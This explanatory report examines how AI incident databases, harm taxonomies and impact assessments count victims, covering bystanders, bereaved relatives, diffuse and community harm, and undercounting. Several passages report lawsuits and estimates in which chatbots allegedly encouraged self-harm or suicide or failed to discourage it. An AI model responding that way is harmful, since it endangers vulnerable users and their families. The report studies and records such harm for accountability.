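# Who is counted when AI causes harm: indirect victims, communities and unresolved cases in AI incident records and impact assessments

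## Who can be a victim of an AI system, and what does it take to count one?

An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system contributes to harm to people, property or the environment. Definitions vary among the organizations that collect incidents, and some include near misses. Examples include a driverless car killing a pedestrian, a trading algorithm setting off a market crash, and the arrest of an innocent person misidentified by face-recognition software. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that public databases have recorded more than 9,000 incidents since 2016. The people harmed are often not the ones using the system. Researchers, engineers and lawmakers all draw on these records, so it matters whose injuries they include.

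### Kinds of victim

A *user victim* is a person who comes to harm while using an AI system. Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 aged 16, was one if his parents' account is right. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had advised him on how to end his life (Arshad 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The parents are *secondary victims*, people who suffer because someone else came to harm. Lawyers usually call such people "indirect victims".

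A *bystander victim* is someone a system harms directly even though they were not using it. Examples are the pedestrian in front of the driverless car and the subject of a deepfake, a synthetic image, video or voice recording that imitates a real person. A woman whose face someone puts into a pornographic video may never have used the program that made it.

*Diffuse harm* is harm spread over many people, each of whom may lose little or be impossible to identify; those people are diffuse victims. Political deepfakes cause this kind of harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 reported incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and found many in which someone had used a deepfake to spread a false story about a politician, a group of voters or a current event. Viewers who briefly believed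 one of these stories were harmed, if only slightly, but nobody could list them all.

*Community harm* is harm to a group as a group, beyond the sum of its members' injuries. Li and colleagues mention several magazines that closed their online submission portals because poor machine-written stories were swamping the editors. One could add up the editors' lost hours, but writers lost an open route to publication that had belonged to none of them in particular, and no sum of individual losses quite captures that. A billing error that costs a million customers five cents each is spread across many people but is not a community harm.

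One event can create several kinds of victim. If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist and throws its passenger against the door, the passenger is a user victim, the cyclist is a bystander victim, and the cyclist's children are secondary victims.

### "Direct" does not mean "user"

The cyclist in that example is a direct victim, but people who design technology often use "direct" in another sense. In *Methods*, a teaching text on technology policy, a "direct stakeholder" is anyone who interacts with a tool, and an "indirect stakeholder" is anyone the tool affects without their using it. In the text's example, doctors and insurers can open an electronic health record and the patient cannot. The doctors and insurers are therefore direct stakeholders and the patient is an indirect one, although an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment only for the patient. A teaching page from Utrecht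 University likewise counts the driver of a car hit by a self-driving car as an indirect stakeholder.

Law and the study of victims classify people by how the harm reached them. The UN General Assembly's 1985 *Declaration of basic principles of justice for victims of crime* refers to the immediate family or dependants "of the direct victim", meaning the person the crime itself injured. In this sense, the passenger in the self-driving car and the other driver are both direct victims, and only their relatives are indirect victims. Using the designers' meaning of "indirect" in a discussion of compensation would put a man run over in the street in the same category as his grieving brother.

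Li and colleagues avoid the word by dividing people into "interacting" and "non-interacting" stakeholders. That is clearer, but their category of individuals beyond the end user includes the subject of a deepfake and, as worded, the subject's mother as well. Distinguishing the subject from the mother requires asking both whether the person was using the system and whether the harm reached them through somebody else.

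*Secondary victim* and *secondary victimisation* also sound alike but mean different things. Secondary victimisation is further harm that a victim suffers from the way others respond. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)2* (2023), on support for victims of crime, covers responses by public and private institutions and by other individuals. The European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE) gives repeated interrogation about the same facts and insensitive comments as examples. A woman shown in a deepfake who has to describe the video to four police officers in turn may suffer secondary victimisation, but this does not make her a secondary victim.

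A secondary victim may also undergo secondary victimisation. During the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers asked the parents for documents about their son's funeral, including eulogies and attendance lists, according to Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, which relays a *Financial Times* report. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". The parents are secondary victims either way, but they have also undergone secondary victimisation if that description is fair and the request was not ordinary evidence gathering.

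### When harm stays unresolved

People call a harm unresolved for at least four reasons, and a record with a single box for "open" or "closed" doesn't distinguish them.

The harm may be *continuing*, with no moment at which the damage is complete. Allmendinger and colleagues report that changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Such a loss continues for as long as the ranking stays the same.

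The cause of a harm may be in dispute. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who say ChatGPT drove their relatives to self-harm or suicide, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* tells of a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. The dispute is over what caused the deaths and who is responsible, not whether they occurred.

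Victims may be unidentified, such as the viewers of a faked video or the internet users whose pictures and posts a developer scraped to train a model. There may be good evidence that people lost something but no way to name any of them.

A harm may also be *without remedy*, when everyone agrees on what happened and to whom but nobody puts it right. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 entries in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The responsible party had made some statement in 51% of them, but some form of remedy appeared in only 15% and compensation in 6%. The true share with a remedy is probably somewhat higher, because the entries rest mainly on public sources such as news articles, and the press seldom learns of private settlements. Still, missing settlements alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap between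 statements and remedies.

These conditions vary independently. A company can pay compensation while the harm continues, and a court can determine what caused the harm while most of the victims remain unknown.

### The tools that record harm and forecast it

An *AI incident database* is a searchable collection of reports about harm that happened or nearly happened. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which is modelled on aviation and road-safety records so that engineers can look up earlier failures and avoid repeating them. Each incident has a field for the *harmed party*, meaning the person, group, institution or interest that suffered. The database records a hazard without a qualifying event separately, as an *AI issue*. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. Most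 of these records depend on the press. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles they come across, so an injury that no journalist covers is unlikely to be recorded.

A *harm taxonomy* is a fixed set of categories for sorting harms by type, severity or victim. Analysts need one to compare incidents across systems, countries or years. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. An MIT tracker uses a language model to read the AI Incident Database's reports and assign each incident a type and a severity. Some taxonomies sort harms by victim instead. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level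 Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) has classes for individuals, communities, institutions, non-human life and abstract values.

An *impact assessment* is a structured forecast, usually made before deployment, of whom a system may affect and how. The organisation that plans to build or buy the system normally writes it, and managers or regulators use it to decide whether the system should go ahead and with what safeguards. The assessment starts with a list of people. In the classroom version in *Methods*, students list everyone who will use the system or be affected by it, including "data subjects", the people about whom it collects information. These lists are long, so the students choose a few groups and give reasons for the choice. The groups they leave out get no further attention, even if the system later harms them. Unlike the editor of an incident database, an assessor can consider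 bystanders before anything has happened to them, but cannot know which forecasts will come true.

### Five choices in any count

Suppose a large city's ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls. On a Friday evening a faulty update pushes urgent calls down the queue, and nobody notices until Sunday night. By then 3,000 patients have waited longer than they should have, by 20 minutes on average. Three of them have lasting injuries that a prompt ambulance would have prevented. The dispatchers, who are the system's only users, are unharmed. The city has several correct answers to the question of how much harm the system did:

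| What the city counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Events | 1 |
| Users who came to harm | 0 |
| Patients with lasting injuries from the delay | 3 |
| Those patients and their eight close relatives | 11 |
| Patients whose ambulance came late | 3,000 |
| Hours of extra waiting | 1,000 |

The *undercount* is the difference between the number of victims in a record and the actual number. As the table shows, nobody can measure it without first establishing the full number, which depends on five decisions.

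One can count events, people or an amount of harm, such as hours, money or years of life. Published totals for AI harm nearly always count events, and sometimes documents. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports covering 1,366 distinct incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). There are more reports than incidents because several articles often describe the same case, and neither figure is a number of victims. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a harmful event or an ongoing episode, with any later lawsuits, as one incident. In their data, a chatbot that told one student to die and search changes that cut off readers from a group of news outlets each count as one incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question how to count when one model harms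 many people, or does so in many separate deployments.

Someone has to decide which people, and which things other than people, can be victims. In the ambulance case, the count is 0, 3 or 11 depending on this decision. Official forms differ on it. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template concentrates on users, while the OECD's allows for groups such as children, trade unions and businesses. A form that covered only users would record no victims of the ambulance failure.

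Almost any severity threshold would include the three injured patients and exclude a 20-minute wait. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" involving a person's health means death or serious harm. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators dropped that test from the final text. A high threshold keeps the number of reports manageable for the officials who must read them, but it also excludes diffuse harm almost by definition, since each victim's share is small. Some writers cited by Sidhu and colleagues want every incident reported for this reason, because harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. A thousand hours of waiting for an ambulance is one example.

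Under the usual *but-for test*, an AI system counts as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened in much the same way without it. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives its editors a version of this test. It would exclude a fourth injured patient whose ambulance was stuck behind a flooded road and would have been late whatever the software did. A looser test, which accepts the system as one contributing factor among others, might include her. The ambulance service can at least run the weekend's calls through the old software to see who would have come first, but no one can rerun the months before a suicide, which is a large part of why the chatbot cases are so hard to settle.

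The number of victims counted depends partly on when the count closes, and that date is often vague. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date but does not define it, so one reporter may enter the day engineers fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped or was remedied. Starting dates are uncertain too. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings and could date 1,036 from when the harm began; for the other 865 they had to use the date in the database. Harm that builds up over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on chatbots, may never have a date, and Li and colleagues expect little of it to appear in databases organised around single events. In the ambulance case, a count that closes on the Monday has three injured patients. A count that stays open until the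 spring may have four, if someone the hospital sent home with a mild complaint turns out to have lasting damage.

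## Which victims do AI incident databases record?

If a local newspaper writes about the ambulance failure and a reader sends the article to the AI Incident Database, the article enters as a report. An editor then decides whether it supports an incident record. Atherton and McGregor set the rules for this decision in the October 2026 version of their guide, and those rules largely determine which victims appear in the database.

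### The five-question test

The editor first checks that there was a specific event, either a single occurrence or a traceable series. The AI system must be identifiable, though the exact model can remain unknown. The system must have helped cause harm, or a credible near miss, that goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source must support the essential facts. The ambulance case easily meets these criteria because the weekend and the system are known and three patients had lasting injuries.

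Editors judge causation with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and a probable answer is enough. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one, so a case would stay in the database even if a dispatcher had ignored an obviously strange queue. Editors also record public allegations without waiting for a court to rule, and add a word such as "allegedly" to the title if the claim is disputed. A lawsuit can therefore be enough to create a record when a family blames ChatGPT for a relative's death.

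None of the five questions concerns who was using the system. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction, so the subject of a deepfake qualifies, as does a user whom a chatbot misled. However, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data to train an AI system, since the AI itself must help to cause the harm. This excludes a large group of non-users, the people whose posts and pictures developers scraped from the internet, unless a system later does something harmful with that data.

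### Filling in the harmed party

The harmed-party field covers people who were harmed or nearly harmed. Editors enter the narrowest group that accurately describes them, and add a person's name only where it helps readers understand the case. If a hiring tool marks down women, for example, "women job applicants" is better than "women", which is too broad, or a label limited to one job type at one company. A pensioner in a local fraud story is recorded under "elderly scam victims". Recording groups spares private people unwanted publicity and lets researchers find every incident that harmed the same kind of person.

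The database would probably list the ambulance patients as "emergency patients". The tag would be the same for one patient or 3,000, because the record has no field for the number of victims. An editor can put the figure in the description, a paragraph of about 500 characters, but a researcher who wants totals has to collect the figures from the descriptions or the attached articles.

Suppose one of the three injured patients dies, leaving a widow. The rules don't exclude her, because the field is for anyone who suffered the consequences, and psychological harm and financial loss both count. But the guide's list of preferred terms has no class for relatives or the bereaved, although it has classes for road users, users of AI coding assistants and parties to legal proceedings. An editor could create one, since the vocabulary is open. Without a standard class, though, different editors will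 choose different labels or none, and nobody will be able to find all the incidents that left a family bereaved.

The widow is more likely to be listed in the field if she sues, because Atherton and McGregor favour naming people who come forward as public plaintiffs or campaigners. If she grieves in private, she will most likely appear only in an attached article. Yet a court that has to deal with a lawyer's AI-invented citations can be listed directly, and so can "judicial integrity".

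Judicial integrity is an interest rather than a person, and the 2026 guide adds four more general interests to the vocabulary: privacy, environmental quality, epistemic integrity (people's ability to know and verify things) and information integrity (the reliability of a particular body of information). These tags make it easier to record harm to a community. If a run of fake news stories leaves a town unable to tell which polling stations are open, an editor can record damage to epistemic integrity without listing the voters. The tag requires a bounded audience, so a general decline in trust in the news would not qualify. Tagging an interest can also leave the people harmed out of the record. For privacy, the guide tells editors to tag the affected people too when they can identify them. The entry for environmental quality has no such instruction, so a record could list a polluted river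 but omit the villagers who drink from it.

### Many victims, one incident

All reports of the same event belong to one incident, even when later ones add victims, correct figures or cover a lawsuit. If the newspaper finds 50 more injured patients, editors add a report to that incident. If the same software failed in the same way in a second city, editors would normally record a *variant*, a separate incident with the same system and similar causes and harms. A coordinated campaign, such as a fraud ring's series of calls in cloned voices, can also be one incident. Editors may add separate records for particular victims if those cases are useful to look up on their own, but Atherton and McGregor warn against creating one for every post, transaction or target.

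Deciding whether to record one incident or several is harder when the victims' losses are severe and differ from one another. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The paper describes a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family. The database listed the scandal as a single incident.

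Large numbers do not turn a nuisance into an incident either. Thousands of complaints about an outage show that the failure was widespread, but the editor still needs a consequence such as interrupted emergency care or material financial loss. So 3,000 late ambulances would probably qualify even without the three injuries. A bank chatbot that kept 3,000 customers waiting for 20 minutes each would not, although the total delay is 1,000 hours in both cases. This seems sensible. It is less clear how an editor should treat a billing error that costs a million customers five cents each. The transactions are traceable, which the guide requires in pricing cases, and the customers lose $50,000 in total. But no single customer loses a significant amount, and the guide has no rule on whether to add small losses together.

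Diffuse harm often comes to light through statistics, but the AI Incident Database does not classify it as an incident until someone identifies specific cases. If a study shows that a lender's model overcharges people in some districts but identifies no particular lending decisions, editors file it as an issue. When the database introduced issues, it defined them as alleged harms that had "yet to occur or be detected", and the current guide keeps almost the same wording. That definition suits a software flaw that nobody has exploited, but it fits the lending study poorly because the borrowers have already overpaid and the researchers have already detected it. The harmed-party field belongs to incident records, so until someone identifies the individual decisions, nobody tags the borrowers as harmed and they are absent from any analysis of incidents.

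Editors used to be more willing to record society-level harms as incidents. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed such harms as incidents, citing a record alleging that YouTube's recommendations pushed election-fraud content disproportionately to viewers who already doubted an election's legitimacy. Under the 2026 rules, an editor would probably file a finding like this as an issue because it is a statistical disparity. The guide discourages piecemeal revision of old records, so similar harms may now be in different categories depending on when they were recorded.

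### The OECD's wider definition

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a broader definition. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms. These are harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to "property, communities or the environment". The OECD separately counts situations that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards.

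The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes the word "circumstance", which allows for harm without a single decisive moment. It also explicitly covers harm to communities and harm done while building a system. If a developer breaks copyright law by scraping photographs, the photographers could be victims of an incident under this definition, but the AI Incident Database would normally exclude them.

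In the definition, "indirectly" describes the system's role in an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) classes a malfunction as a direct link between system and incident. It classes misuse, human error and the operation of a system that appears lawful but breaks the law as indirect links. So when someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman, the system's link to the incident is indirect, although she is a direct victim. The distinction was not designed to cover victims' relatives, but read literally, the definition includes at least some of them. If a driverless car kills a man and his widow falls ill from grief, the car has indirectly led to harm to her health.

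### Victims in the OECD's news feed

The OECD's monitor finds incidents through the press, so the breadth of the definition matters less than it might. Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles by event. Language models then sort roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. For each incident or hazard, a model writes the details, including the affected stakeholders, from three articles in different outlets.

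Visitors to the OECD monitor's website can filter incidents by affected stakeholder. The options are consumers, workers, business, government, general public, children, women, trade unions, civil society and "other". If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, she and her husband presumably both count as general public, so the filter cannot separate bystander victims from secondary ones.

Relatives may also be missing from a victim's record because of timing. The monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Bereaved families often speak publicly, or sue, months after a death. The monitor may then record the death and the lawsuit as two incidents, with the victim in one and the parents in the other, which would inflate the incident count.

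Perset and colleagues' reporting framework is meant to supplement news reports by letting people submit incidents themselves. They took 88 possible criteria from four existing systems, kept 29 and made seven mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Submitters can leave out the two criteria that concern who the victims are and how many there are: the list of affected stakeholders and a measure of the harm, such as deaths, injuries, money lost or the number of people affected.

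Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory part short to make reporting easier. That is a good reason not to require numbers, since an early reporter may not know them. Sidhu and colleagues likewise suggest that a question about the number of users harmed may belong in a follow-up report. Ease of reporting is a weaker reason for making the stakeholder list optional, because anyone who can describe an incident and rate its severity generally knows what kind of person it hurt. At least three of the four systems that Perset and colleagues drew on also included this criterion.

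The list has entries for consumers, children, workers, trade unions, business, government, civil society, general public and "other", but none for relatives or bystanders. People submitting a report can identify themselves as either a user of the system or an affected stakeholder, so the form allows for victims who are not users. A cyclist could therefore report her own injury, but she would have to choose "general public" or write something under "other". National authorities can make more criteria mandatory when they adopt the framework, so a regulator could ask about bystanders and families.

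### Must an incident be sudden?

The AIAAIC Repository's definition of an incident would exclude many slow harms. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an incident is "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Potential harm is enough, so near misses qualify. The Google ranking changes that cost Turkish news outlets their readers might also qualify, because the traffic fell abruptly. A gradual loss of critical thinking among chatbot users would not. An injury that never becomes public is not an incident under this definition, so it would not count as one the repository missed. But AIAAIC also collects "controversies", so it can include a slow harm if enough people complain about it.

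### How much is missing?

In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Much of the difference comes from how each one groups stories. A single entry in the AI Incident Database may cover one harm or hundreds.

The paper proposes SORT, a template for defining what to count before counting it. Analysts specify a *subject* (who or what is at risk), an *opportunity* (what exposes the subject to harm), a *risk event* (the harm to count) and a *timeframe*. The paper applies SORT to chatbots and self-harm. The subject is conversations between chatbots and people in the United States, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it,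 and the timeframe is a year.

A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024, each an individual suicide. For 2025 it found twelve, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Two of the twelve accounted for almost all of the increase in harms. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Three others were reports of safety tests, in which nobody seeking help was at risk.

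The OECD's monitor gave 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general trend stories, three individual cases remained, with four people harmed. Both sources therefore overcount in some respects, so an analyst might conclude that the true figure is lower than recorded.

The AI Incident Database almost certainly undercounts this kind of harm. The researchers made a separate estimate from OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with estimates of how many people in the United States use chatbots and how often the chatbots respond badly, and arrived at about 2.4 million conversations with a bad response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Even the highest figure from the database is less than 3% of the 2025 estimate. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave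 like ChatGPT, and a bad response is not the same as an injury, but the gap is too wide for these caveats to explain it. The researchers also estimated that the relevant conversations roughly tripled between the two years, so the share with a bad response fell even though the total rose.

They conclude that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This depends on missing victims outnumbering duplicates and false allegations, which is a safe assumption for private conversations with chatbots. It is less safe for fatal driverless-car crashes in the United States, for example, because reporters and regulators follow them closely and each may generate several entries.

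SORT does not require the subject to be a user. An analyst could choose parents of teenagers who use companion chatbots as the subject and count how many lose a child to a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, though the data would be hard to find. To fill in the template, the analyst would have to decide whether to count bereaved parents or bereaved families. In incident records, whoever happens to fill in the field makes that choice.

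### Who drops out along the way

The same paper describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm and then recognise the AI system's part in it. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. Differences between kinds of harm multiply across these stages. If four in five harms of one kind pass each filter, about 26% reach the database, compared with fewer than 2% of a kind for which only half pass each filter.

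People in the first group tend to be articulate, well-resourced English speakers who suffer dramatic harm. People in the second are more often poor or live in remote places, and their harm is slow or hard to trace. In the paper's example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

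Atherton and McGregor acknowledge similar biases in their own database. They expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm done through ordinary administration. Reliance on a small group of volunteers adds to the unevenness, as 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions counted in the *pragmatic classification* paper. The OECD says that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and the press's interests also shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some received a smaller share of the coverage over time, so a theme can fade from the data while people are still being harmed.

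### Why editors insist on events

There are still good reasons to build a database out of bounded events. Another editor can check a dated event against its sources and tell whether two articles describe the same one. The company involved can answer a specific allegation. Engineers looking for earlier failures need to know what the system did and in what setting. Counts of similar events are also easier to compare than counts that mix car crashes with general social trends.

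The rule also protects against speculation. Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether YouTube's election-fraud recommendations directly harmed the people who received them. Calling the episode harmful depends partly on the view that polarised political argument damages society. That view may be right, but if editors accepted every such claim, the database would soon include their political theories as well as people's injuries.

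The people missing from AI incident databases are mainly victims of diffuse harms, and better scoring of the recorded incidents cannot add them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of each incident, does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. For harms that are very common or very private, SORT recommends surveys, along with data from the companies that run the systems. Its self-harm estimate depended on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. Google had released no comparable figures for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026.

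Editors could tag harmed classes on issues as well as incidents, without loosening the definition of an incident. A researcher looking for overcharged borrowers would then find the lending study, even though it would stay out of the incident count.

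## Do harm taxonomies have a place for indirect and spread-out harm?

Analysts sort the incidents in a database using a harm taxonomy, and their totals leave out any victim who fits no category. The main taxonomies all have room for groups, and most have room for society or the environment, but none has a category for victims' relatives. Harm spread over many people often has a category, but almost nothing is recorded under it.

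### CSET's four elements

CSET published its AI Harm Framework in July 2023, after its annotators spent a year working through about 100 incidents. Under the framework, something is an AI harm only if an entity experienced actual harm (a "harm event") or potential harm (a "harm issue"), and that harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.

An "entity" can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product, a government agency or the natural environment. It need not have used the system, so a cyclist, a neighbourhood and a river all qualify.

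The direct link requirement is stricter. A clear chain of events must connect the AI's behaviour to the harm, and the harm must pass the but-for test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set its brakes after a maintenance check. CSET does not count this as AI harm, but it does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's software struggled to recognise jaywalkers. Secondary victims can still qualify under this rule, but each extra step in the chain gives an annotator another reason to doubt the link.

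CSET also has more confidence in classifications of tangible harm than of intangible harm. A broken arm is easy to verify, but annotators often disagreed about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect disappointment, others emotional distress. CSET's caution is reasonable, but it also applies to grief and lost trust, which are both intangible.

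CSET expects organisations to adapt the framework, and its own adaptation for the AI Incident Database is narrower. Tangible harm must affect a specific entity that could in principle be identified. Intangible harm need only affect a group that an annotator can characterise, such as the people whose pictures trained an image generator. But this version records only three intangible harms: detrimental content, differential treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. CSET left psychological harm and privacy for possible later editions.

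These conditions exclude many incidents. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 59 of the 82 annotated incidents from the information and communication sector meet CSET's definition of AI harm, compared with 6 of 15 in education and 14 of 16 in law enforcement. The charts do not show which condition the excluded incidents failed.

### A deepfake, two parents and a profession

If someone puts a woman's face into a pornographic video and her parents find out, how would the AI Incident Database version of the taxonomy treat the woman and her parents? How would it treat illustrators whose fees are falling as clients turn to image generators?

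The woman is the easiest case. CSET gives deepfake pornography as an example of AI harm, with damage to reputation and mental health. The adapted version has no category for either effect, but it has one for detrimental content, and the database's field guide, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, lists deepfakes there. So she is counted because the video is a deepfake, not because of its effects on her. If she loses her job over it, she also has a tangible financial loss.

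Her parents are identifiable people, and they would not be distressed if the video did not exist. The general framework could include them if an organisation added a category for psychological harm, which CSET suggests as an option. The adapted version gives annotators no way to record the parents' distress. If they pay for their daughter's therapy, though, an annotator could record that expense, because financial loss is tangible.

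CSET defines financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, which covers commissions that never arrive. An illustrator whose publisher cancels her contract and uses a generator instead would probably meet every condition, but illustrators as a profession would not. For tangible harm, the field guide rejects a class that annotators can only describe in general terms. The looser rule for groups applies only to intangible harm, and lost income is tangible. It is also hard to show that fees would have held up without AI, because magazines were closing anyway.

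Even for the victims it accepts, this version counts only deaths and injuries. Its injury total includes harm as slight as a scraped elbow, but it has no field for the number of people who lost money. The first edition of the taxonomy had an overall severity scale, and its definition of "minor" harm, as given in the AI Incident Database, mentioned limited damage to social stability. The second edition dropped that scale, and CSET planned to add severity and spread to the framework later.

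### MIT's severity scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of harm in 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Ten categories come from CSET's work: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

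*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how an early version of the tool, with ten categories, rated harm. The language model first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. A second request then rated each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. A relative overlooked in the first step therefore cannot affect the rating. From spot-checks, Mylius estimated that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more disagreement in the qualitative categories. MIT's current pages differ on how far the tool has been checked. The harm taxonomy page states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, while *How is AI harming us?* states that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

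Unlike CSET's version, the tracker also rates indirect harm separately. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 export in which each incident has a direct, an indirect and an inferred rating for each of ten types of harm. The indirect rating covers secondary or mediated harms. If the new psychological category works the same way, the parents' distress can now be recorded as indirect harm. But the export does not link ratings to particular harmed parties, so a high indirect score could reflect a mother's grief, an employer's loss of a worker, or the victim's own later troubles.

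The scale captures little spread-out harm because it rates incidents one at a time, as the environmental category shows. An older, undated page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reported that only one incident had a direct environmental score above negligible. The current pages give no count, but the June 2026 export allows an estimate. Giudici and colleagues calculate a summary score that rises as incidents move up the severity scale. The score would be 0.25 if every incident were negligible, and for direct environmental harm it is 0.2499. Their other figures are consistent with an average of about five of the 1,498 incidents being above negligible on each of the three ratings.

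Environmental harm nevertheless comes first in the same paper's main ranking, which uses indices of concentration to measure how unevenly incidents fall across the five severity levels. It ranks high mostly because the category is nearly empty, with almost all incidents on the bottom level. Its score on one index is 0.461, and the formula gives 0.462 when all incidents share a level. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they also suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities.

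An older view of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected*, separated people harmed from people exposed to risk, with cut-offs at 1,000 and 1 million. This distinction is useful in cases like the ambulance example, where everyone who called that weekend was exposed but only some were harmed. But the view included only incidents of medium or high severity, so it would probably have excluded the five-cent billing error regardless of how many people the error affected. The page's address now leads to a general timeline of incidents, although the June 2026 export still had fields for numbers of people.

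### Taxonomies with a societal layer

Other researchers treated harm to society as a separate category. In 2022 Laura Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of risks from language models that included environmental and socioeconomic harm. In 2023 they proposed a framework for evaluating AI systems at three layers: capability (what the system can produce), human interaction (what happens when people use it) and systemic impact (what it does to society, the economy and the environment once it is widespread). Illustrators' falling fees would belong in the systemic layer. Evaluators can use the layers to decide where to look for harm, but not to determine who the victims are.

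Both works are still in use. Sidhu and colleagues trace MIT's *domain taxonomy*, which sorts incidents by type of risk rather than severity, back to the 2022 list. The taxonomy kept a domain for socioeconomic and environmental harm, which had 24 of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 export, compared with 567 for malicious actors.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on the 2023 framework for its taxonomy of harm to children. It coded 1,331 incidents, giving each one individual-level harm and one population-level harm where the reports allowed. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The paper coded the individual harm as sexualisation and the population harm as toxic content. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and police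 handcuffed the student. The paper coded the individual harm as loss of rights and freedoms and the population harm as erosion of due process.

Coders who are asked for a societal harm in every incident will tend to supply one. For 112 incidents, the reports did not support any individual-level category, yet 110 of those still have a population-level code. A coder can fairly say that wrongly handcuffing a student damages due process, but the code records the type of damage and not the amount. Jiao and colleagues are also inconsistent about bystander victims. They describe population-level harm as harm that reaches children who never interacted with the system, and give children in synthetic media as an example. But the girls in Almendralejo never used the app, and their own injury is coded as individual. That seems right, since someone can be a bystander without being part of a diffuse group.

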